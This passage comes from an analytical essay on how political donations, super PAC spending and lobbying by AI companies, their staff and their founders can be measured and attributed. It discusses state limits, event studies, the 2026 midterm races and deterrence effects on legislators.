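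State rules differ, and states have passed most of the AI laws in dispute. In California, a business may give a legislative candidate $5,900 per election, the same as an individual, according to the FPPC's *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings*, a chart from the state's campaign finance regulator. The limit for governor is $39,200 (Inside Political Law (2025) reported both increases). "Company X gave to Senator Y" can therefore be true of a California state senator. California is also stricter about employer information. A campaign must return a gift of $100 or more within 60 days if it doesn't have the donor's occupation and employer on file, under a statute reproduced in Public.Law's *Government Code section 85700*.

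Companies in California also spend money on politics in other ways. A CalMatters analysis, republished by Piedmont Exedra as *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), found that major AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million to influence state politics in 2025. That figure combines campaign money, lobbyists' fees and donations to nonprofits that lawmakers had asked the companies to support.

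New York lets a corporation give $5,000 a year in total, under the statute published by the New York State Senate. But each separately incorporated subsidiary has its own limit, and gifts to committees that spend independently of candidates are exempt, according to the Business Council of New York State's *NYS Campaign Contribution Limits* (2022). When a limited liability company gives, the state attributes the money to its owners in proportion to their stakes. A business's gift can therefore appear under individuals' names and be mistaken for their own, the reverse of the usual mistake of treating employees' gifts as their employer's.

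FEC records omit gifts to candidates for state office. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act while they were state legislators, and both later ran for Congress. The staff donations that journalists have counted went mostly to their federal campaigns or to groups backing them. A researcher has to search California's records to find what a company gave to the other legislators who voted on SB 53.

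### One headline, five sources

In an invented example, a website reports that Company X put $100,000 behind a member of Congress. The money could have come from five sources.

| Source | Amount | Who chose the member |
|---|---|---|
| Company treasury, given directly | $0 | Nobody, since the law forbids it |
| Company PAC | $5,000 | The company, using money that employees gave to the PAC |
| Executives and founders | $14,000 | Two founders, who gave $7,000 each |
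| Other employees | $41,000 | Twelve engineers and researchers, one of whom left the company two years ago |
| Outside group | $40,000 | The managers of a super PAC that got a quarter of its funds from Company X's treasury |

The member received only $60,000 of the $100,000. The super PAC spent the other $40,000 on advertisements without consulting the campaign. Company X supplied a quarter of the super PAC's funds, so its proportional share of that spending is $10,000. Together with the PAC's $5,000, that makes $15,000 over which the company had some control. Whether to count the founders' $14,000 as the company's is a matter of judgement, because founders may be acting for the company, a party or a cause.

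Before asking whether Company X captured the member, an observer needs to know whether it wanted the member in office. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 30% chance that it did. A company that wanted the member elected might give through its PAC with a probability of 0.6, and a company that didn't with a probability of 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a PAC gift raises the observer's estimate from 30% to 72%. Gifts from a dozen engineers might have a probability of 0.5 if the company wanted the member elected and 0.4 if it didn't. That ratio is 1.25, so their gifts would raise the estimate from 30% to only 35%. The engineers gave eight times as much as the PAC, but their gifts are much weaker evidence of what the company wanted.

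The headline could even state the opposite of the company's position. If Company X's PAC had supported the member's opponent, a website that added up employees' donations would still list the company among the member's backers. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires intent and action by the industry, and an engineer's personal gift meets neither requirement unless the company organised it.

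### The dispute over OpenSecrets' totals

The same problem affects the best-known national figures. In January 2023 OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, reported that "business interests" had spent $3.5 billion in the 2022 election cycle, 14 times as much as labour. In *Business Interests Did Not Spend $3.5 Billion on Political Contributions in 2022*, Greven (2023) objected that nearly $2 billion of this came from individuals, whom OpenSecrets had classed as business interests because they worked for a business. A supermarket cashier who gives $250 because of a candidate's views on abortion counts as a business interest, and so does one who gives to Bernie Sanders hoping for higher corporate taxes. The comparison with labour is also skewed, because donors have to name their employer but not their union.

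Greven was writing for the Institute for Free Speech, which campaigns against restrictions on political spending and so has a reason to want the business total to look small. The objection to counting the cashier's donation in that total is still sound.

Greven mentions in a footnote that OpenSecrets leaves out retirees and reclassifies a gift as ideological if the donor also gave to a PAC that gave to the same candidate. The second rule would miss many AI donors. A researcher who gives to Bores and to a super PAC devoted to AI safety looks like an ideological donor, but super PACs don't give to candidates, so the rule as Greven describes it would leave the gift to Bores under "business".

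Greven would count only the money that business PACs contributed, which was $341.3 million, or five times what labour PACs gave. That count is too narrow because it excludes what companies give to super PACs from their treasuries. About $1.2 billion of the $3.5 billion came from neither individuals nor PACs, and Greven does not discuss it. The business PAC money was nearly 4% of the $8.9 billion spent on the 2022 federal elections, not 0.4% as Greven states.

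### Evidence that the employer matters

Employees' donations do have some connection to their employers' interests, though. Jan Stuckatz's *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (2021) linked employees' donations to those of their companies' PACs at 12,737 US public companies between 2003 and 2018. It found that 16.7% of the employees' donations went to candidates their employer's PAC also supported.

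That percentage is hard to interpret alone. Five-sixths of the donations went elsewhere, and some of the overlap would occur by chance, since well-known incumbents attract money from many donors. Stuckatz therefore followed the same pairs of company and legislator over time, which removes explanations that stay constant, such as a legislator representing the district where the company has its headquarters. Both executives and ordinary employees gave more to politicians whom the company supported. Their donations matched the company's most closely for powerful, moderate politicians who were valuable to the employer, a pattern one would not expect from donors moved mainly by ideology.

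Stuckatz also used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that experienced some event with the change over the same period in a group that did not. Here the event was a company PAC abruptly shifting its money between the parties. Suppose the Republican share of employees' donations rises from 40% to 45% at companies whose PACs swung towards the Republicans, and from 40% to 42% at companies whose PACs didn't. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, or three percentage points. The changes Stuckatz actually found were "modest". They may mean that employers influence their staff, but the method assumes the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. If a new bill alarmed both a company and its workers, both might have changed their giving without either influencing the other.

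The evidence on executives is more direct. Kellogg Insight's *When Executives Donate to Politicians* (2020) describes a study by Edoardo Teso, an economist at Northwestern University, of 401,557 corporate leaders at 14,807 large companies between 1999 and 2018. Over 40% of these leaders made political donations, compared with less than 1% of Americans. Together, the leaders supplied 19% of all the money the FEC recorded.

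To separate strategy from ideology, Teso looked at what happened when a member of Congress joined a committee that dealt with the donor's industry. The appointment presumably doesn't change the member's ideology, but it makes the member more useful to the donor's company. Company leaders became 11% more likely to donate to that member. This is a relative increase, so a 1% chance would become about 1.1%. Leaders also give more to members relevant to their company than to other members, and Teso attributes 13% of that difference to deliberate influence-seeking, which leaves most of it to other causes.

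Leaders were also 31% more likely to donate to a sitting member in election cycles when their company was lobbying the federal government. This is weaker evidence of a joint strategy, because companies lobby most when Congress threatens them, and executives then also have personal reasons to donate. Leaders who donated to members of Congress gave an average of about $12,000 over the period. Teso thinks this is too little to buy a policy but enough to help the company's lobbyists gain access.

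Both studies give reason to separate executives' donations from other staff's and to treat neither as pure noise. But Stuckatz's comparison would hardly work for the leading AI developers. OpenAI has no company PAC, and Anthropic announced one only in April 2026, according to *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, an analysis in Transformer, which covers the politics of AI. When the analysis appeared, Anthropic's PAC had not chosen any candidates, so the company's employees had no PAC choices to follow.

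### Errors in the records

A person's name and employer can change between filings, and executives who sit on several boards can choose which company to name. To address this, Teso matched donation records to a commercial database of executives' careers, and suggests that the law should require donors to list all their employers.

AI companies' staff change jobs often, which makes these errors more likely. Transformer found $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024. In Transformer's own tracker, one Anthropic researcher's gifts to a group supporting Bores appear as $550,000 from "Ziegler Daniel" and $240,000 from "Daniel Ziegler". The group's total is right, but a program counting names would find two large donors instead of one very large one. Job titles don't help much either, because many donors at Anthropic are listed as "Member of Technical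 Staff", which could mean a safety researcher or someone who maintains the servers.

The totals leave out other donors. Someone who leaves an AI company with valuable shares and writes "retired" on the form may have more at stake in a bill than a new employee does, but a search for the company's name will miss them. It may also miss donors' spouses.

Small donors are missing too, because the FEC itemises a person's gifts only once they add up to $200. This probably matters little at Anthropic, where the median gift to a campaign was $3,500, the most one person may give a federal candidate per election. It would matter more at a company with thousands of low-paid workers.

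### Donations from AI companies' staff

The fullest comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic is *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), which uses federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and was written for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The table combines its figures with October 2026 totals for Anthropic's treasury and PAC from *Anthropic*, a page of Transformer's tracker. For OpenAI's own money, the table relies on Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, which reports a memo that OpenAI sent to its staff in February 2026.

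| Source | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Company treasury | $40 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation | Nothing to PACs or political nonprofits as of February 2026 |
| Company PAC | $360,074 raised from staff | None |
| Executives and founders | Dario Amodei: $1 million to Public First, a related PAC | Greg Brockman and his wife: $50 million to Leading the Future, which opposed Bores, and MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump |
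| Other employees, to outside groups | $2.2 million to Public First; $790,000 to Dream NYC, which backed Bores | $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance and $200,000 to Dream NYC, which both backed Bores |
| Other employees, to candidates | $254,000 to Bores; about $200,000 to Wiener | $86,000 to Bores; about $90,000 to Wiener |

Anthropic's column is hard to interpret because the company, its chief executive and its staff all donated in the same direction. This would happen if employees were following the company's lead, but also if people who worry about AI risk chose to work at Anthropic and would have backed Bores wherever they worked. The second explanation is a selection effect among employees rather than legislators.

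At OpenAI the two explanations predict different things. Its president was paying for a campaign against Bores, and the company had opposed Wiener's SB 1047, yet some staff gave to Bores or Wiener, who had each written a safety bill. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that OpenAI's employees "are not blindly following what their employers are doing". But only 16 of them gave directly to Bores and 17 to Wiener, and according to Transformer many of the largest donors appear to work on safety. The gifts show that some staff disagree with OpenAI's leaders, but not what most staff think.

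Bores also had donors at companies that had no part in this rivalry. By June 2026 he had received $73,800 from employees of Google, $23,000 from employees of Microsoft and $16,250 from employees of Meta, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Staff of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had given $95,190 to Bores and $71,380 to Wiener by March (Transformer's *Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving*). The foundation sells no AI models, so it has no competitors that a safety law could burden. Gifts from employees of so many organizations suggest that shared beliefs explain much of the giving. Transformer, whose main donor is Coefficient Giving, points to the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money where it will do the most good, and to public threads on the forum LessWrong that urged support for particular candidates.

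This weakens the charge that Anthropic was buying influence through its staff, but it supports the separate charge that safety-minded donors are steering legislators. A donor with sincere beliefs may also have a financial motive. An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company could gain from a law that raises its rivals' costs, even if they support the law for other reasons.

News reports often omit these distinctions. After Bores lost his primary in June 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote of "the two AI companies that had just spent $27 million" on the race. The money came from outside groups. Leading the Future's donors included Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, while OpenAI had told its staff that it was not funding such groups. On the other side, some of the money for Bores came from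 individual employees, including a few at OpenAI. Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million by then, but a spokesman said the group could spend it only on educating the public about AI policy. That restriction may have little effect, since the gift could free the group's other money for other purposes. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot calculate Anthropic's share as they could for the invented super PAC. Unlike the Fortune report, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) names the person who gave and the kind of group that received the money.

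In the race for governor of California, Meta gave $245,000 from its treasury to a committee supporting Xavier Becerra, and Anthropic employees gave Becerra at least $255,000 directly in the weeks after the June primary, as Mission Local (2026) reported in July. Meta's gift was a corporate decision, while the employees' total required at least seven separate decisions because each employee could give at most $39,200. A strategist who had worked for one of Becerra's defeated rivals called his new backers in the technology industry "savvy investors" who knew who was going to win. If that is right, the employees' gifts look more like the access-seeking that Teso found among executives than like support for a cause.

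Founders' donations are the hardest to classify. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026). Shultz, a critic of the company, found the Blackburn donation only by searching state databases. Brown's few earlier donations had not gone to Republican candidates, and Shultz connects the change to Anthropic's efforts to win over the Trump administration. Teso's results make this plausible, but Brown's political views may have changed instead, and donation records can't show which explanation is correct.

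### A total worth reporting

A useful total would separate the five sources, and would distinguish money a candidate received from money others spent on the candidate's behalf. It would also give the number of donors and the share that came from the largest, because a few people can account for most of the money. Transformer lists $5.29 million in personal donations from Anthropic's employees as of October 2026. Seven people, including Amodei, gave about three-quarters of it, to Public First or Dream NYC. At Google DeepMind, one engineer gave $250,000 of the roughly $320,000 that Mission Local counted.

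Readers would also need to know what the company wanted from the bill when its employees donated, and whether it had asked them to donate. An email from management recommending a candidate, or a fundraiser at the office, would connect the employees' money to the company far better than the employer box on a donation form does.

Finally, the total should be compared with donations by similar people elsewhere. If 15% of Anthropic's safety researchers and 15% of OpenAI's had given to Bores, the employer would explain little. If the figures were 15% and 5%, something about the employer would matter, though perhaps whom it hires rather than what it tells them. Researchers who moved between the two companies could help settle which. If they gave to the same kinds of candidates before and after the move, they probably brought their politics with them. The donor whom the filings wrongly placed at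 OpenAI had made this move, so correcting the dates of such job changes would help with this comparison as well as fix the totals.

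## When donations arrive, and what election spending changes

Even when a company clearly made a donation, the record doesn't show what the company got in return. Journalists often look at the timing, because a donation that reaches a legislator a week before a vote on an AI bill looks more like a payment than the same donation a year earlier. Economists and political scientists use a more careful version of this reasoning, called an event study.

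### How an event study works

The researcher starts with an event that makes some legislators more useful to a donor, such as a committee taking up an AI safety bill. The researcher then applies the difference-in-differences design that Stuckatz used for employees' donations, with legislators whom the event did not affect as the comparison group:

*effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)*

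Suppose AI companies' PACs gave the members of a state senate's technology committee an average of $1,000 each in the month before the committee scheduled a hearing on the bill, and $4,000 each in the month after. If gifts to other senators rose from $800 to $2,800 over the same period, most of the increase for committee members had nothing to do with the hearing. The estimated effect is the $3,000 increase for committee members minus the $2,000 increase for other senators, or $1,000 per member. Researchers usually calculate the gap between the two groups for many months instead of two, because any widening before anyone knew about the hearing must have another cause.

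The comparison group matters because donations cluster at certain times for reasons unrelated to any particular bill. Candidates for Congress report their fundraising every quarter and want to show a large total, so they press donors hardest in the last days of March, June and September. Donations can therefore rise around a vote in late June even if the vote didn't cause the increase. Members also hold fundraisers in Washington when they are there to vote. California's legislature ends its two-year session on 31 August of an election year, so the final votes on SB 1047 came about ten weeks before a general election.

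Some states restrict political donations while the legislature is in session. Colorado, for example, bars lobbyists and their clients from donating to legislators during the regular session. The legislature replaced the state's AI Act in the last days of its 2026 session. A lobbyist's donation in late May might therefore look like a thank-you, even if the lobbyist gave then because it was the first chance in four months.

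Another problem is that when a bill has many events, gifts will often fall near one by chance. If an AI bill and its rivals produce 20 hearings, amendments and votes in a year, spread evenly, and an investigator counts any gift within seven days before or after one as suspicious, the suspicious periods cover 300 days. About 82% of gifts would fall inside them even if donors chose their dates at random. An investigator should therefore choose the event and the length of the window before looking at the gifts.

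### Do donors get access, effort or policy?

A legislator can't sign an enforceable contract to vote a certain way, so a donor who pays early risks getting nothing. Giving close to the vote reduces that risk. The economist Thomas Stratmann tested this idea in a 1998 paper on farm groups' PACs and found that their gifts clustered around votes on farm legislation. The timing suggests the donors probably expected something from the votes, but it doesn't show that they received it.

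Floor votes may be the wrong event to compare donation dates with for AI bills, which change most in committee and in private negotiation. The political scientist Amy McKay studied lobbyists' personal donations to members of the committees that drafted the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. In committee, a legislator can help a donor without casting a visible vote.

Committee posts seem to attract money. In January 2025, Representative Brett Guthrie became chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much federal technology legislation. PACs gave him $1.6 million over the next nine months, up from $651,800 in the same months two years earlier, and about 100 had never given to him before, News From The States reported. Comparing the same months accounts for the election calendar, but there is no comparison group. Parties also expect chairs to raise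 money for colleagues, so Guthrie may have asked more donors for money.

*Money in Exile* (Powell 2014), a study with Justin Grimmer, reports a pattern that is harder to explain away. When a party loses many seats in Congress, it also loses committee places, and some of its members have to leave their committees against their will. These removals result from national elections, not from anything the members did for donors. Powell and Grimmer found that industries regulated by a committee gave less to members who had lost their places, and that their PACs redirected the money to new committee members from the opposite party. Partisan donors gave more to the removed members, presumably to help them keep their seats.

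The business donors were apparently paying for access to whoever held the post. Shared political views do not easily explain their donations, since the new recipients came from the other party. But Powell and Grimmer measured what donors did, so they conclude only that business PACs "at least anticipate" an influence on policy.

Because the Democrats won the 2026 congressional elections, another group of members will lose their committee seats in January 2027. If the PACs of Google, Microsoft and Meta drop the Republicans who lose their seats on Energy and Commerce and start giving to the Democrats who replace them, this would suggest the companies want access to the people writing AI bills. If the PACs keep giving to the same Republicans, shared beliefs would be a better explanation.

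*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, directly tests whether donors get more access. The advocacy group CREDO asked 191 congressional offices to meet with CREDO members from their districts. All of these members were campaign donors, but CREDO chose at random which offices to tell. According to a news report quoted on Election Law Blog, 2.4% of the offices that thought they were meeting ordinary constituents made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available, compared with 12.5% of the offices that knew they were meeting donors.

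Random assignment rules out the selection effect, since the two groups of offices differed only by chance. But the result rests on only about a dozen such meetings, so the true ratio could be well above or below five to one. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman point out that the offices didn't know these donors, and argue that big donors must get access even more easily. This is plausible, but a leading AI developer may gain less from donating than CREDO's members did, because legislators already want to talk to it about its models.

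The experiment measured access, not what the legislators did afterwards. But unequal access can distort honest consultation. If a company's engineer meets the chief of staff while a university researcher meets an intern, a legislator who sincerely wants to learn about AI may still hear mostly one side.

Donations may affect how much effort legislators put into a bill, a step between granting access and setting policy. In 1990, Richard Hall and Frank Wayman reported that House members took a larger part in committee work on a bill, such as speaking and offering amendments, when interested groups had given them money. Without random assignment, they could not fully separate the effect of the money from the donors' choice of members who already cared about the issue.

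The best evidence on whether companies profit from donating comes from close elections. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch collected data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 publicly traded firms over more than three decades, and summarized the results for the Cato Institute. They looked at races where a firm had given to only one candidate. When such a race ends 50.1% to 49.9%, the outcome is largely luck, so firms that backed narrow winners should otherwise resemble firms that backed narrow losers. If politicians repay their donors with profitable policies, the first group's share prices should rise relative to the second's.

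They found almost no difference. A second method, which followed betting markets during uncertain Senate campaigns, gave nearly identical results. Fowler and his colleagues could rule out an average benefit above 0.3% of a firm's value for each additional official it had supported. For a company worth $1 trillion, that would still allow a gain of up to $3 billion, so they accept that a small donation might be worthwhile for a large firm.

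A company that backed the losing candidate can also donate to the winner after the election. *PACs covered their bases with post-election contributions* (Salant, 2025) reports that Google's PAC gave $2,000 to Representative Matt Cartwright's 2024 re-election campaign, then $2,000 to Rob Bresnahan after Bresnahan beat him. The second donation cannot have been meant to help Bresnahan win. If many firms do this, those that backed losers may end up with the same access as those that backed winners, and Fowler's comparison would show no benefit even if access were valuable. The comparison would also miss a policy that benefited every company in an industry equally, such as preemption of state AI laws.

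The two results are therefore compatible. Donors can get more meetings without becoming measurably richer, either because meetings rarely change policy or because their rivals can also get meetings by donating.

### The $50 million claim about an AI rule

In September 2026 The Lever, an investigative news outlet, connected donations from technology leaders to the end of a federal AI rule. The rule, which the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, would have required AI companies to report regularly on their development of the technology. The Lever's Freddy Brewster summarized the story as "money in, regulations out".

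The table takes the dates of the proposed rule, the gifts and the withdrawal from Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026), which reported Brewster's findings. It adds the history of the presidential order behind the rule.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden orders the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers |
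| July 2024 | The Republican Party's platform promises to repeal Biden's order |
| 11 September 2024 | The department proposes the reporting rule |
| January 2025 | Trump takes office and repeals the order; Tools for Humanity, a company linked to Sam Altman of OpenAI, gives $5 million to MAGA Inc. |
| March 2025 | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz give MAGA Inc. $9 million |
| June 2025 | Elon Musk gives it $5 million |
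| September 2025 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife give it $25 million |
| By the end of December 2025 | The administration formally withdraws the rule |

These gifts total $44 million, and the largest came less than three months before the withdrawal. But at least $39 million came after Trump had repealed the order that the rule was meant to carry out. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) described the order as already repealed on 24 January 2025. The repeal did not automatically end the rule, because the department could have kept it under older legislation, but it was a strong sign that the administration would not finish it. Republicans had promised to repeal the order before the rule existed.

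The date of the withdrawal also may not be when officials decided to drop the rule. The government publishes its list of planned rules about twice a year, so a rule can stay on the list for months after officials have lost interest in it. The Brockmans' gift may have come after that decision but before the formal withdrawal.

Suppose an observer starts with a 30% probability that the 2025 gifts ended the rule. The withdrawal was certain if they did, and perhaps 90% likely even if they didn't, because of the promise and the repeal. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the withdrawal raises the probability only to 32%.

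A weaker version of the claim survives this test. Technology leaders were already donating to Trump's side in 2024, and those gifts, or the hope of them, may have helped shape the original promise. Brewster also reviewed documents that he said showed AI companies campaigning against the rule. If he is right, the companies wanted the outcome, and the claim passes that hoop test. A researcher could test the claim further by comparing this rule with other Biden-era proposals that depended on repealed orders but had no wealthy opponents. If the administration dropped those just as quickly, the donations would explain little.

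Later events do not suggest that the donors bought lasting favour. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* cites an October 2025 NBC News report that AI companies and investors had annoyed the White House by donating to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that Brockman also funds. The report came a month after the Brockmans' gift. According to a Politico story summarized in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), by June 2026 AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling his administration's improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. Donors may still get some favours even if they are refused others.

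Timing claims can also become impossible to refute. In July 2026, *Crypto Investor Twins Gave MAGA Inc. PAC $10 Million After Regulatory Win* (Brewster, 2026) reported gifts from Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss that came after the administration moved to cancel an enforcement action against their cryptocurrency exchange. Such a gift may well be a reward. But if a gift before a decision counts as a payment and one after it as a reward, every donor with business before the government will look guilty. An accuser has to say which order of events would count against the accusation.

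The same test applies to money from the other side. Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action in February 2026. By then, California had enacted SB 53 and New York had enacted the RAISE Act, so the donation did not produce either law, though it might influence later ones.

### How a super PAC can influence legislators it never attacks

The donors discussed so far give money to legislators. A super PAC can also influence a legislator by threatening to pay for advertisements against them at the next election, and that kind of influence may leave no donation to find.

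Suppose a super PAC can afford to attack one of the 20 state legislators sponsoring an AI safety bill, and each sponsor thinks an attack would lower their chance of winning the next election by 20 percentage points. Since nobody knows who the target will be, each sponsor faces an expected loss of one point. Fifteen decide the bill isn't worth that risk and withdraw. The super PAC then attacks one of the five who remain.

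The records would show spending against one supporter of the bill and none against the 15 who gave way. A researcher comparing spending with votes would find that the targeted legislator kept supporting regulation, and might conclude that the spending had failed. If all 20 had withdrawn, the threat would have succeeded completely without any spending. The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan called this the "iceberg theory" of campaign contributions, because actual spending may be only the visible part of an interest group's influence.

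A threat only works if legislators believe it, and the cryptocurrency industry had worked hard to make its threats believable. After Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024, the industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, took credit for his defeat. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) quotes Brian Armstrong, who runs the exchange Coinbase, as saying that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Leading the Future copied Fairshake's model when it launched in August 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. The resemblance is undisputed, although the center has a stake in this fight because its political arm sponsored SB 1047.

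A super PAC's reputation for spending can also exceed what it actually spends. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* predicted that Leading the Future would likely be the biggest source of cash in the election. AI super PACs on all sides ultimately spent about half as much as Fairshake alone. A legislator deciding in early 2026 whether to sponsor a bill would have had only the prediction.

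Under Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, a public threat is better evidence of intent than most donations, because the group has stated what it wants and what it will do. It is harder to show that the threat changed policy.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, not counting state races, according to figures from Molly White's tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The main networks had opposite aims, and each ran separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

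| Network | Funding | Aim | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Around $100 million at launch; donors include Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each) and the Brockmans | Light regulation and one national set of AI rules overriding state laws | Alex Bores, whom it opposed, lost his primary; Darline Graham, whom it supported, lost in South Carolina |
| Meta's groups | $65 million, before refunds of $25 million | State politicians friendly to AI development | Active mainly in state races |
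| Public First | Significant backing from Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the related Public First Action | Stronger safeguards | Bores lost with its support; Gabe Evans, whom it opposed, lost in Colorado |
| Guardrails Alliance | Donors include OpenAI employees | Stronger regulation | Laurie Buckhout, whom it opposed, lost in North Carolina |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors by late September. The center campaigns for stricter rules on political money. Its total is useful for showing how much a few donors can give, but it can't be read as pressure for one policy, because it combines Anthropic's money with that of people paying to defeat the candidates Anthropic's allies supported.

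The most expensive fight between the networks was the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Nobody can tell from one result how many votes the money moved. Even if the attacks caused Bores's defeat, they did little to change Congress's views on AI, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. The more important effect may be on other legislators, who saw that writing a state AI law could bring an $8 million campaign against them, and that the other side would spend even more in their defence.

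In November's competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most supporting Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan reported that two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, while White counted nearly $4.1 million of AI money. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

Public First had mixed results too. It spent $600,000 against Evans, a Republican who lost his Colorado seat, but it also spent $960,000 in the primary on Rhett Marques, a Republican who then lost in Alabama. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either camp lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

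These defeats are weak evidence that voters rejected the candidates because of the AI money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger over data centers helped them. On election day, voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A super PAC that supports Republicans in a good year for Democrats will lose many close races whatever its advertisements are about.

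Claims of electoral success need just as much care. Fairshake said it had supported the winner in about 92% of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost. Leading the Future also put most of the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election into safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited by Stan. Such spending hardly affects who wins, but it may make the winner grateful, so a super PAC could gain access through safe races even with a poor record in close ones.

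Some donors seem to have lost confidence before election day. Meta got back $25 million of its $65 million in October, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Leading the Future still finished with just over $20 million, enough to pay for two more campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores.

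Congress had not moved steadily toward the network's position either. While Leading the Future campaigned for a national standard, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the bill's preemption. This counts against the idea that the super PAC was dictating the bill's terms, though without the threat of its spending the sponsors might have dropped preemption altogether.

### How a researcher could detect deterrence

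White argues that these super PACs' power in Congress depends largely on lawmakers' fear of them, and that the 2026 results have given lawmakers less reason to be afraid. Researchers can test what this predicts about legislators' behaviour even when nobody has spent money against those legislators.

One suitable event is Leading the Future's announcement in November 2025 that Bores would be its first target. A study would compare state legislators who were running for Congress or defending a competitive seat with those about to leave politics, who had no election to lose. It would count the AI safety bills each legislator sponsored in the session before the announcement and the session after it.

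Suppose, using invented numbers, that sponsored bills per legislator fell from 0.50 to 0.40 among exposed legislators and rose from 0.50 to 0.55 among those leaving. The estimated effect is −0.10 minus 0.05, or −0.15 bills per legislator. Across 200 exposed legislators, that would be 30 fewer sponsorships, even if the super PAC had spent money against only one of them.

Around the same time, in December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which gave every state legislator a new reason to hesitate. New York enacted the RAISE Act that month, so some legislators there may have felt the job was done. Comparing the two groups removes these effects only if they were equally strong in both. Legislators with an election ahead may also have been busier than those leaving, and so sponsored fewer bills of every kind.

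As a second comparison, the researcher could count bills on an AI subject that Leading the Future did not oppose, perhaps fake sexual images. If exposed legislators' sponsorship of those bills had also fallen by 0.12 relative to the comparison group, the threat could explain only 0.03 of the original 0.15. The researcher should also run the calculation for an earlier year when no super PAC had made a threat. A similar effect in that year would mean that the method was picking up something other than a super PAC's threat.

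The November results allow a test in the opposite direction. If fear was holding legislators back and the defeats reduced it, sponsorship of AI safety bills in 2027 should rise most among members whom a super PAC could plausibly remove. Comparing Democrats in close seats with Democrats in safe ones would help separate lost fear from the effect of the Democrats' new majority. Researchers could test the safety side's influence similarly by checking whether Republicans in close seats became less willing to sponsor preemption bills after Public First campaigned against Evans.

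Few legislators sponsor AI safety bills, so these studies could probably detect only large effects. They would also miss a legislator who kept sponsoring a bill but agreed to remove its strictest clause. A fall in sponsorship would not by itself show capture, because a bill that legislators abandoned out of fear might have been a bad one. Interviews with the legislators who withdrew could show what they feared, particularly if they had since left office and no longer needed to worry about the next campaign.

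## What lobbying reports reveal

Ordinary lobbying in Washington leaves a record, though a super PAC's threat may not. Federal law requires companies that employ lobbyists to report every three months which subjects they lobbied on, who did the lobbying and how much it cost. These disclosures show that a company took an interest in a bill, but rarely what it wanted from the bill.

### One company's quarterly report

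Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is a typical example, though more detailed than some. The first page identifies the company and has a box for its total lobbying expenses, a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. Seven more pages each cover a general subject, such as computers, defence, energy or labour, that Anthropic chose from a standard list. Each lists the issues, the lobbyists who worked on them, and the chambers and agencies contacted.

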